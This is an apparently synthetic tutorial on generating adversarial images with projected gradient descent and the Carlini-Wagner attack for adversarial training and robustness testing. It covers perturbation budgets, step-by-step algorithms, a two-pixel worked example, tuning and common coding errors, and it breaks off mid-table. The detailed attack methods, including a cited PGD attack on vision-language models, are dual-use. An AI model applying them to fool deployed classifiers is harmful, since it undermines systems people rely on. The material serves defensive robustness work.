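# Generating training examples with projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack

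## Adversarial examples and the purpose of training on them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The best-studied examples are images. An attacker adds a faint, often invisible pattern to a photograph, and a model that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it, usually with high confidence. Adversarial training generates such images while the model is learning and trains it to label them correctly. The two best-known ways of making them from a model's gradients are projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the model's error while keeping the change to the image within a fixed limit, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the model mislabel the image.

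Most proposed defences against adversarial examples have failed against stronger attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists adversarial training as one of three families of defence that have held up, along with randomised smoothing (taking the most likely prediction under random noise) and formal verification. It also notes that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on unaltered images. Newer kinds of model are also vulnerable. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran PGD on the images given to LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two open models that answer questions about pictures, and both lost accuracy.

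Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning; researchers were fooling linear spam filters in 2004. Work on attacking image networks began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimiser, to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. Training on the results seemed to help a little, but each example required its own optimisation, which was too slow to repeat throughout training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this practical with a method that needs only one gradient. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the smallest-change problem with much stronger optimisation and broke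 defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then proposed a defence that specifies which changes to allow and trains the model to keep its loss low on the worst of them, using PGD to search for those changes.

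### From pixels to a loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Three collections of labelled images recur in this literature:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits as grey images of 28 × 28 pixels, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 holds colour images of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 numbers each, also in ten classes.
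- ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

From these numbers the network computes one raw score per class, the logit zᵢ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Training requires a measure of how wrong the prediction is, usually the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct class y. The loss is about 0.01 when p_y is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

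Ordinary training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's parameters, θ, and changes the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. Backpropagation computes both gradients. The pixel gradient has one entry for each pixel value. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel raises the loss, a negative entry means that darkening it does, and the size of the entry gives the rate.

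A classifier with two pixels and two classes is small enough to work through by hand. Let the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other class be

m = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.6

The classifier is right whenever m is positive. For the image (0.6, 0.4), m = 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the classifier is correct, but by a small margin. It gives the true class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), about 0.60, and the loss is about 0.51. The gradient of the loss with respect to the two pixels is roughly (−1.20, +0.80), so darkening the first pixel or brightening the second increases the loss. Per unit of change, the first pixel has 1.5 times the effect of the second.

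### What an attacker may know and change

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the model should output. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, which makes it easier. Both PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack are white-box attacks, meaning that they use the model's parameters and gradients. Few real attackers have that much access, but Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. The access requirement is hardly a problem for adversarial training, since whoever trains the model has its gradients.

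Three norms measure how much an input has been altered. The last column gives each norm's value when the small classifier's two input pixels change by −0.1 and +0.1.

| Norm | What it measures | Value for (−0.1, +0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many pixels changed | 2 |
| L2 | ordinary straight-line distance | about 0.141 |
| L-infinity | the largest change to any single value | 0.1 |

None of them matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede.

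The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity budget of 8/255 per colour channel. Image files commonly store each channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker may move every channel of every pixel up or down by as many as eight levels at once. Mądry and colleagues write the same budget as ε = 8. For MNIST they use 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is a large change but leaves the digits legible because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper. With a budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can be expected to label correctly.

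Budgets are easy to misread across papers because the norms and pixel scales can differ. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, so an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allow quite different perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results at ε = 0.1, but on preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their figure can't be used directly as a budget on raw pixels. Many models rescale their inputs in this way, so it is safest to add the perturbation to the original image before rescaling and to keep every altered pixel between 0 and 1.

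### The fast gradient sign method

The one-step method of 2014 is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and PGD grew out of it. Its formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

where ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The reasoning is short. Suppose that within the budget the loss behaves like a straight-line function of the pixels. Then the total rise in loss is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient entry times its change. An L-infinity budget lets each pixel move by up to ε whatever the others do, so the sum is largest when every pixel moves the full distance in its own harmful direction. Only the sign of each entry matters, and a pixel with a feeble effect moves as far as one with a strong effect.

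On the two-pixel image the signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.1 the image moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5), m drops from 0.4 to −0.1, and the classifier gets it wrong. In general m falls by 5ε, because the magnitudes of the weights, 3 and 2, add up to 5. At ε = 8/255 it would fall only to about 0.24, and the classifier would still be right. Since m is a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the budget lowers it more than FGSM does. The same holds for any two-class linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised that to 99%.

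In a linear model, the damage an attack can do grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same, so it can be much greater with thousands of pixels than with two. With 3,072 inputs whose weights average 0.01 in size, shifting each input by 8/255 in the worst direction moves m by about 0.96. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave too linearly. The attack does work on them. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, a maxout network (a design whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% at ε = 0.3.

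The attack's success does not show that the explanation is correct, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's central assumption, that an image and its FGSM version lie in one region where the network is linear. It found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The gradient at the original image can therefore be a poor guide to the loss further away. PGD addresses this by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. How much this helps depends on the perturbation budget, ε. Mądry and colleagues found that for small ε the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM produces examples near those PGD finds.

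### The highest loss and the smallest change

An attacker might want to know how high a model's loss can go within a given budget, or how small a change is enough to cause an error. PGD searches for the first quantity and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the second.

Both questions have exact answers for the two-pixel image. Within an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the highest loss is about 0.74, at (0.5, 0.5). The smallest L-infinity change that brings the image to the boundary between the classes is 0.4/5 = 0.08, and any larger change in the same direction flips the label. An adversarial example therefore exists within a budget of 0.1 but not within 0.05. The second answer doesn't measure how high the loss can get at 0.1, which is what the first answer gives. Even at a budget of 0.05, some permitted version of the image has the highest loss, and a model can learn from it because that loss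 is higher than the original's.

On a real network, both searches return estimates, and any error makes the model look more robust than it is. A PGD run that stalls returns a lower loss than the true maximum, and a Carlini-Wagner run that stalls returns a larger distance than the true minimum or finds no adversarial example at all. Carlini and Wagner therefore treat an attack as giving only an upper bound on robustness, which may be useless if the attack is weak.

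### Why training on the answers might help

Standard training minimises the loss on the training images and places no explicit condition on nearby images. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a deep network is flexible enough to keep its answer steady around each training image, but that the training procedure has to encourage this. Training on the nearby image with the highest loss, with the original label attached, does so directly. If the loss is low on the worst permitted change, it is low on all of them, so no permitted change can fool the model.

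In the two-pixel classifier, FGSM at budget ε reduces the margin from m to m − 5ε, where 5 is the sum of the absolute weights. The original image has a margin of 0.4 and a loss of 0.51. Its worst neighbour at ε = 0.1 has a margin of −0.1 and a loss of 0.74, so training on it creates stronger pressure to change the parameters. Training can lower this loss by raising m or by reducing the weights that an attacker can exploit.

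Adding random noise to the training images takes less computation than generating adversarial examples, but it protects poorly against them because random noise seldom points in a direction that increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST. They trained a maxout network with half the weight of the loss on clean images and half on FGSM examples, which they recomputed against the current model throughout training. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two control networks, trained on random noise with the same limit per pixel, had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on FGSM examples.

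The trained network still assigned an average confidence of 81.4% to its mistakes. A more serious limitation of the 17.9% error rate is that the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large perturbation budgets fitted the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD.

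## Running a PGD attack

PGD repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and pulls the image back whenever a step takes it outside the perturbation budget. The user chooses the budget ε, the step size α, the number of steps K and the number of restarts R. Below, x is the original image with pixel values between 0 and 1, y is its correct label, and xᵗ is the image after t steps.

### The algorithm

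With an L-infinity budget, the attack on one image goes as follows.

1. Random start: for every pixel value, draw a random number between −ε and +ε, add it to x, and clip the result to the range 0 to 1. This gives x⁰.
2. Input gradient: run the model on xᵗ, compute the loss for the correct label, and backpropagate to the pixels to get g = ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y). The parameters θ stay fixed throughout.
3. Signed step: compute z = xᵗ + α · sign(g).
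4. Projection: clip each value zᵢ to the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, where xᵢ belongs to the original image.
5. Valid pixels: clip each value again, to the range 0 to 1. The result is xᵗ⁺¹.
6. Repetition: return to line 2 until K steps are complete.
7. Restarts: run lines 1 to 6 again from a new random start, R times in all, and keep the best result.

Projecting a point means replacing it with the nearest point in the allowed region. An L-infinity budget limits each pixel value separately, and squared distance is a sum with one term per value, so clipping each value to its allowed range gives the nearest point.

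The best result in line 7 depends on the purpose. Adversarial training needs the image with the highest loss, while a robustness test needs any image that the model misclassifies. With three or more classes, these can be different images. Suppose one step produces an image to which the model gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the correct class first. The loss is 0.92, and the model still classifies the image correctly. Another step produces an image with probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The loss is only 0.80, but the model misclassifies the image. A robustness test that saves only the highest-loss image would miss this error, so it should check the predicted label after every step.

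Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the whole attack takes K × R of each per image. A robustness test can avoid much of this computation by skipping images the model already gets wrong and dropping an image from later restarts once a run has fooled the model.

### Why the step uses the sign

The signed step follows the same reasoning as FGSM. A small step d changes the loss by about g₁d₁ + … + gₙdₙ. When each entry of d can be at most α in size, this sum is largest at dᵢ = α · sign(gᵢ). With other norms, PGD likewise takes whichever step within the allowed length makes the sum largest.

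If the L2 length may be at most α, the entries share one allowance. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the sum can't exceed α‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the L2 length of the gradient, and it reaches that value only when d points in the same direction as g. The step and the projection for an L2 attack are therefore

z = xᵗ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

x + ε · (z − x) / ‖z − x‖₂, if ‖z − x‖₂ is greater than ε

The projection shrinks the whole perturbation by one factor until its length is ε, and leaves it alone if it was already short enough.

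Optimisation textbooks use a slightly different step from either of these, adding α · g, where g is the gradient itself. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, notes that practitioners prefer several FGSM steps to that version. The length of a raw gradient step varies with the model's confidence. In the two-pixel classifier the gradient is (1 − p_y) × (−3, +2), so it is 40 times smaller when the model is 99% sure of the right answer than when it is 60% sure. A signed step always moves a pixel by α unless its gradient entry is exactly zero. Mądry and colleagues say they use signed steps because this makes the step size easier to choose. Cevher also notes that the literature is wrong to call an ascent method "descent". The name makes sense only if one thinks of the attack as descending on the negative of the loss.

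### Two pixels, step by step

The two-pixel classifier has margin m = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.6 and starts from the image (0.6, 0.4). This example uses ε = 0.1 and α = 0.03, and omits the random start to keep the numbers easy to follow. The gradient signs are (−1, +1) everywhere, so each full step darkens the first pixel by 0.03, brightens the second by 0.03 and lowers m by 0.15.

| Steps taken | Image | m | Cross-entropy |
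|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.40 | 0.513 |
| 1 | (0.57, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.576 |
| 2 | (0.54, 0.46) | 0.10 | 0.644 |
| 3 | (0.51, 0.49) | −0.05 | 0.718 |
| 4 | (0.50, 0.50) | −0.10 | 0.744 |

After the third step, the classifier mislabels the image. The fourth step would move the image to (0.48, 0.52), but neither pixel may differ from its original value by more than 0.1, so projection returns the image to (0.50, 0.50). Any further steps end at the same point.

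FGSM reaches (0.50, 0.50) in one step, so repeating the step gains nothing here. It helps on a deep network, where following the first gradient may darken a pixel that would increase the loss more if brightened.

A random start changes how many steps the attack needs. The worst starting point is the opposite corner of the box, (0.70, 0.30), where m is 0.9. Four steps from there reach only (0.58, 0.42), where m is 0.30 and the classifier is still right. Someone who stopped there would record the image as robust, although an adversarial example exists. Seven steps are enough to find it. From other starting points, the pixels can reach their limits at different times. From (0.52, 0.33), for example, the first pixel reaches its limit after one step and stays there, while the second needs five more.

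The L2 attack fails on the same image. With an L2 budget of 0.1 and the same step size, each step lowers m by about 0.108, and projection stops the fourth step at about (0.517, 0.455). There m is 0.039, so the classifier still labels the image correctly. The boundary is 0.111 from the original image in L2 distance, just outside the budget.

### Choosing the step size, the steps and the restarts

A pixel that starts at one end of its interval has to travel 2ε to reach the other, so K steps of size α should cover at least that distance (Kα ≥ 2ε). When Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 20 steps, a pixel could travel 40/255, or two and a half times the width of its interval. Their MNIST setting of ε = 0.3, α = 0.01 and 40 steps lets a pixel travel 0.4. That is less than 2ε = 0.6 but enough for most pixels, because nearly all MNIST pixels are close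 to 0 or 1, where the valid range cuts off about half of the interval and leaves about 0.3 to cross.

*On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) analyses an idealised PGD that takes infinitely small steps along the gradient and, once a pixel reaches its limit, moves only the others. The loss never falls along such a path, although the path can end at a saddle point (a point with zero gradient that isn't a maximum). With steps of finite size, the loss can fall, since a large step can jump over a narrow peak. Very small steps may use up the available iterations before the image reaches a region of high loss.

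The best evidence on step size comes from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which compared steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. Each step size was tested with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. A step of ε/4 with momentum found the most errors on more models than any other version. The 2ε step did best mainly on models whose gradients mislead the attack, so if a very large step beats a moderate one, it is worth checking whether the gradients are misleading.

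More steps and more restarts both find more errors, as Mądry and colleagues' results on their adversarially trained MNIST network show.

| Steps | Restarts | Gradients per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The first 60 extra gradients lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and the next 1,900 lowered it by another 2.5. On the CIFAR-10 network, increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, and other settings reportedly made no significant further difference.

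For a first test on CIFAR-10, a step size of ε/4, 20 steps and a handful of restarts are reasonable, but further tests should follow. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that running known attacks with their default settings is not enough, because the attacks' designers tuned those settings on existing defences, and the same settings may work badly on a new one. The usual check is to raise the number of steps, with everything else fixed, and see whether accuracy keeps falling.

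### Telling whether a run has converged

The quickest way to check a PGD run is to plot the loss against the step number for individual images, because a batch average can look smooth even when the attack has failed on many images. When the attack is working properly, the loss climbs steeply and then levels off, and runs from different starting points end at similar values. Mądry and colleagues saw this pattern in 20 runs per image on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

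| What the curve does | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Still rising at the last step | Too few steps | Raise K |
| Rises, then jumps up and down | Step too large | Halve α and continue from the best image |
| Stays near zero from the start | Gradients have vanished | Count the zero entries, then change the loss |
| Falls from the first step | Wrong sign | Check the update formula |
| Levels off at very different heights across restarts | Many unequal maxima | Raise R |

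Croce and Hein turn the second row into a numerical rule. At set checkpoints during a run, they count how many steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. If fewer than three quarters did, or if the best loss hasn't improved while the step size stayed the same, they halve the step size and resume from the best image so far.

The loss curve must level off before the attack has converged, but a level curve doesn't show that the attack has found the highest loss. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using seven step sizes from 2ε to ε/100. At every step size, the runs tended to level off at a lower loss than Croce and Hein's adaptive version of PGD reached.

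A sweep over the number of steps can mislead in the same way. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained without adversarial examples. They ran PGD with five restarts at ε = 8/255 and averaged each gradient over five passes because the network's internal state starts at random. Accuracy was 79.80% after 10 steps, 77.90% after 20, 76.51% after 50 and 76.10% after 100. PGD was still missing errors at 100 steps, even though doubling the steps from 50 had lowered accuracy by only 0.41 points. Adversarial examples made against a different network, a ResNet-50, lowered accuracy to 70.59% within the same budget. Habibi and colleagues accept that a stronger attack might lower accuracy further.

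### Common coding errors

Most mistakes in PGD code raise no error message. They produce a number that looks plausible, usually one that flatters the model.

Many mistakes in running a PGD attack come from mismatched pixel units. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8 assumes pixels from 0 to 255. If someone copies it into code whose images run from 0 to 1, the budget no longer limits the perturbation, and accuracy collapses. The opposite mistake, using a budget of 8/255 on images that run from 0 to 255, lets each pixel change by only about 3% of one brightness level, so the model appears almost perfectly robust.

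Input normalisation has a similar effect. Suppose a model subtracts a mean of 0.5 from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation of 0.25. If the code applies a budget of 8/255 after this rescaling, the real change to the image is at most 2/255, a quarter of the intended budget. Clipping the rescaled values to the range 0 to 1 is worse. They should run from −2 to 2, so clipping turns every darker-than-average pixel into an average one, and the model then fails because the image is damaged. Making the normalisation the first layer of the model avoids both problems, since the attack then works on the original pixel values and backpropagation accounts for the rescaling.

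A common mistake in the clipping lines is to centre the interval on the latest image instead of the original. Each step then gets a new budget, so after 20 steps of 2/255 a pixel may have moved by 40/255 rather than at most 8/255. The clipping also belongs inside the loop, because if it happens only at the end, the later gradients are computed on images that the attacker isn't allowed to use.

With an L-infinity budget, the order of clipping to the budget and clipping to valid pixels does not matter, because the original value lies inside both intervals. With an L2 budget, both orders give a legal result, but shrinking the change to the budget first can leave part of the budget unused and weaken the attack. For example, if the original image is (1.0, 0.5), the budget is 0.1 and a step proposes the change (+0.3, +0.4), shrinking first gives (+0.06, +0.08). Clipping to valid pixels then removes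 the first entry and leaves a change of length 0.08. Clipping first gives (0, +0.4), which shrinks to (0, +0.1) and uses the whole budget.

The sign of the step depends on the goal. An untargeted attack adds the signed gradient of the loss for the correct label, to raise that loss. A targeted attack puts the chosen wrong label into the loss and subtracts the signed gradient, to lower it:

z = xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, target))

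Using the wrong sign for the gradient step helps the model. For example, subtracting the step when the loss uses the correct label moves the two-pixel image to (0.7, 0.3), where the loss is 0.34 instead of 0.51. If accuracy under attack is higher than clean accuracy, the sign is the first thing to check.

Printing a few numbers after each attack catches most of these errors. The largest change to any pixel value should be at most ε, and it usually equals ε after enough signed steps. All pixels should lie between 0 and 1, and the loss should be higher than it was on the original image. Another good test is to run the attack with a very large budget. A budget of ε = 0.5 is enough to turn every image grey, so if the model still scores well above chance, the attack is failing.

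### Whether PGD finds the highest loss

A deep network's loss has many local maxima within the budget, and PGD is not guaranteed to reach a good one. Earlier researchers had assumed that the inner maximisation was intractable and used a linear approximation instead. Mądry and colleagues measured how much the starting point matters. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, continuing until the loss levelled off, and did so for both an ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one.

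For each image and network, the final losses were tightly grouped, with no extreme outliers. The runs ended at different maxima, which were about as far apart as two random points in the box (about 1.4 in L2 distance for the CIFAR-10 budget), and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single FGSM step could not have found them.

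From this they conjectured that PGD is a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks, meaning attacks that use only the gradients of the loss. They suggested that no such attack will find much higher maxima than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD will resist all of them. They compared this to cryptography, where security proofs assume an attacker with limited computing time. As further support, they attacked their PGD-trained networks by using PGD to maximise Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which replaces cross-entropy with the difference between logits. This caused no more errors than ordinary PGD did. Accuracy on MNIST was 94.0%, against 93.2% with ordinary PGD, both after 40 steps. On CIFAR-10 it was 46.8% after 30 steps, against 45.8% after 20 steps of ordinary PGD.

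Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss. If PGD reached some higher maximum from one starting point in 30,000, 100,000 random starts would miss it less than 4% of the time. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a region half as wide as the box in every direction fills only about one part in 10⁹²⁵ of its volume, and random starts would never land in it. All the runs also used the same loss and the same kind of step, so a weakness in either would affect every run and the results would still agree. The conjecture is therefore weaker than some people make it sound. Fox and colleagues, for instance, describe it as a claim that PGD can find the worst-case perturbation.

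Later tests support the conjecture fairly well on the network that prompted it. Croce and Hein attacked a version of the Mądry CIFAR-10 network with a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. PGD with an adaptive step and the same cross-entropy loss lowered that to 44.75%, and a combination of four attacks lowered it to 44.04%. Fixed-step PGD had missed errors on only about three images in every hundred. On the MNIST network, a random-search attack that uses no gradients lowered robust accuracy from the originally reported 89.62% to 88.56%. PGD had therefore not found every adversarial example within the budget, though this doesn't contradict a claim about gradient attacks.

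On other defences the gap can be enormous, and the usual culprit is the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is

∇ₓ L = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, 1 − p_y and every other pᵢ are almost zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. For example, if we multiply both logits of the two-pixel classifier by 1,000, its predictions don't change, so (0.5, 0.5) still fools it. But the margin at the original image is now 400, and the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The computed gradient and its sign are therefore zero, and PGD started from the original image never moves.

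Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 defence that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. Running 100 steps of PGD had little effect until they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction. Their attack with an adaptive step size only lowered accuracy from 81.30% to 79.67% when it used cross-entropy, but lowered it to 41.16% with a loss that depends on ratios of logit differences. The choice of loss also mattered on average across all 43 models. PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 left a robust accuracy of 54.84% when it maximised cross-entropy and 50.42% when it maximised the margin loss.

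## Running a Carlini-Wagner attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack takes an image and a wrong class, and returns the closest image it can find that the model assigns to that class, along with its distance from the original. Unlike PGD, it sets no limit in advance on how far the image can change. Carlini and Wagner built versions for L2, L0 and L-infinity distance. The L2 version is the most widely used, and the L0 version calls it repeatedly.

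### Turning the constraint into a penalty

For an image x and a target class t, the problem is

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i

where δ is the change and C gives the predicted label. A gradient method can't handle the first condition directly, because the label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. PGD has an easier job, as Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, explain. A budget restricts only δ, so projection can enforce it, but no simple projection can enforce a condition on the model's prediction.

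Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function f that is zero or less when the model outputs class t, and add it to the distance as a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the distance. If c is too small, the optimiser leaves the image almost unchanged and the attack fails. If it is too large, the optimiser moves the image towards the target class but does little to keep the distance small.

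Their choice of f is the margin loss, written here for an altered image x′ with logits zᵢ:

f(x′) = max(max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − z_t, −κ)

The first term is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so it is positive while another class leads and negative once the target does. With κ (kappa) at 0, f stops falling when the two classes tie, and the optimiser can then lower the sum only by shrinking the change. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until the target leads by κ, which produces a more confident mistake but a larger change to the input. Because κ is measured in logits, its effect depends on how large a model's logits usually are.

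Carlini and Wagner ran only targeted attacks. For the untargeted case, Rony and colleagues give

f(x′) = max(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}, −κ)

where y is the correct class. This is faster than attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result, but often less accurate.

### The L2 attack, step by step

The pixels must still stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner guarantee this by optimising a new variable w in place of the pixels:

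x′ᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of w gives a valid pixel. The attack then goes as follows.

1. Starting point: set wᵢ = arctanh(2xᵢ − 1), which reproduces the original image. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so move it very slightly inwards first.
2. Penalty weight: choose a value of c.
3. Optimisation: compute x′ from w, evaluate ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), backpropagate to w, and update w with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each variable to its recent gradients. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.
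4. Record: whenever the model assigns x′ to class t, keep x′ if it is closer to x than the best result so far.
5. Search over c: if the run succeeded, try a smaller c; if it failed, try a larger one. Repeat lines 1 to 4, narrowing the range by binary search.
6. Rounding: convert the best image to whole pixel values from 0 to 255 and check its label again.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) points out that many implementations skip line 4 and return the last image they reached, although an earlier one may be closer to the original. Errors in line 1 are also easy to miss. For example, code that starts from arctanh(xᵢ) turns a pixel of 0.4 into 0.7 before the attack begins. Converting w back to pixels before the first step and comparing them with the original image catches this error.

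When Carlini and Wagner compared possible objectives, they tried 20 values of c per image and ran Adam for 10,000 steps on each. That is 200,000 gradients per image, 10,000 times as many as a 20-step PGD run. Fewer steps would usually have been enough, since 1,000 steps came within 5% of the optimum in 92% of cases. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum produced equally good examples but took longer. The attack can also start from several random points to avoid poor local minima. These are drawn from a ball around the image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

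The search over c is hard to skip because the best value varies between images and models. In a test on MNIST with values from 0.01 to 100, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes than necessary. The smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best for 70% of images and within 30% for 98%. Rony and colleagues found that the best c for individual MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and that adversarially trained models often needed higher values. A value of c tuned on an ordinary model may therefore fail on an adversarially trained one.

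Since the attack has no distance limit, it should eventually fool the model on every image. Cinà and colleagues treat any failure at unlimited distance as a sign that something is wrong with the attack. The distances need a separate check, which is whether they shrink when the number of Adam steps is doubled.

Rounding pixel values to whole numbers matters more here than for FGSM at a large budget, because the changes can be smaller than one brightness level. If rounding undoes the misclassification, Carlini and Wagner search nearby images with whole-number values by changing one pixel value at a time. They report that this search always restored the attack, and their success rates are for rounded images.

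### Two pixels, one boundary

The two-pixel classifier has margin m = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.6, which is 0.4 at the original image (0.6, 0.4). With two classes and κ = 0, f equals m when m is positive and 0 otherwise. While m is positive, the penalty form has its minimum at δ = (−1.5c, +c), where the margin is 0.4 − 6.5c. This margin is positive when c is below 0.4/6.5, or about 0.0615.

| c | Image at the minimum | m | L2 distance |
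|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | (0.555, 0.430) | 0.205 | 0.054 |
| 0.06 | (0.510, 0.460) | 0.010 | 0.108 |
| 0.0615 | (0.508, 0.462) | 0 | 0.111 |
| 1 | (0.508, 0.462) | 0 | 0.111 |

The classifier still labels the image correctly after the first two runs. For any c of 0.0615 or more, the minimum is at the nearest point on the boundary. The two classes tie there, so the attack saves an image just beyond it. In practice, a large c still causes problems because each step across the boundary can overshoot.

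On the 0-to-255 scale, the original image is (153, 102) and the boundary point is about (129.5, 117.7). Rounding gives (129, 118), which the classifier misclassifies by a margin of only 0.008. If the first pixel had rounded to 130, the classifier would have labeled the image correctly.

Setting κ to 0.2 requires m to reach −0.2 and increases the distance to 0.166. The next table compares both results with the point where PGD stopped under an L-infinity budget of 0.1.

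| Attack | Image | L2 distance | L-infinity distance | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | (0.508, 0.462) | 0.111 | 0.092 | 0.693 |
| PGD, L-infinity budget 0.1 | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.141 | 0.100 | 0.744 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.2 | (0.462, 0.492) | 0.166 | 0.138 | 0.798 |

The κ = 0 result lies inside PGD's budget but has a lower loss than PGD's, because going further past the decision boundary would not have improved the attack's objective. With κ = 0.2 the loss is higher than PGD's, but the first pixel has moved by 0.138, which exceeds the budget. No value of κ corresponds to a fixed budget across a dataset, because the distance needed to reach a given margin varies between images.

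### Comparing seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner chose the margin loss by experiment. They tested seven functions f, each with three ways of keeping pixels valid, on 1,000 random instances. The table gives each function's mean L2 distance on MNIST using the tanh method, with success rates in brackets. The easiest target is the wrong class that needed the least change, and the hardest is the one that needed the most.

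| Objective | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
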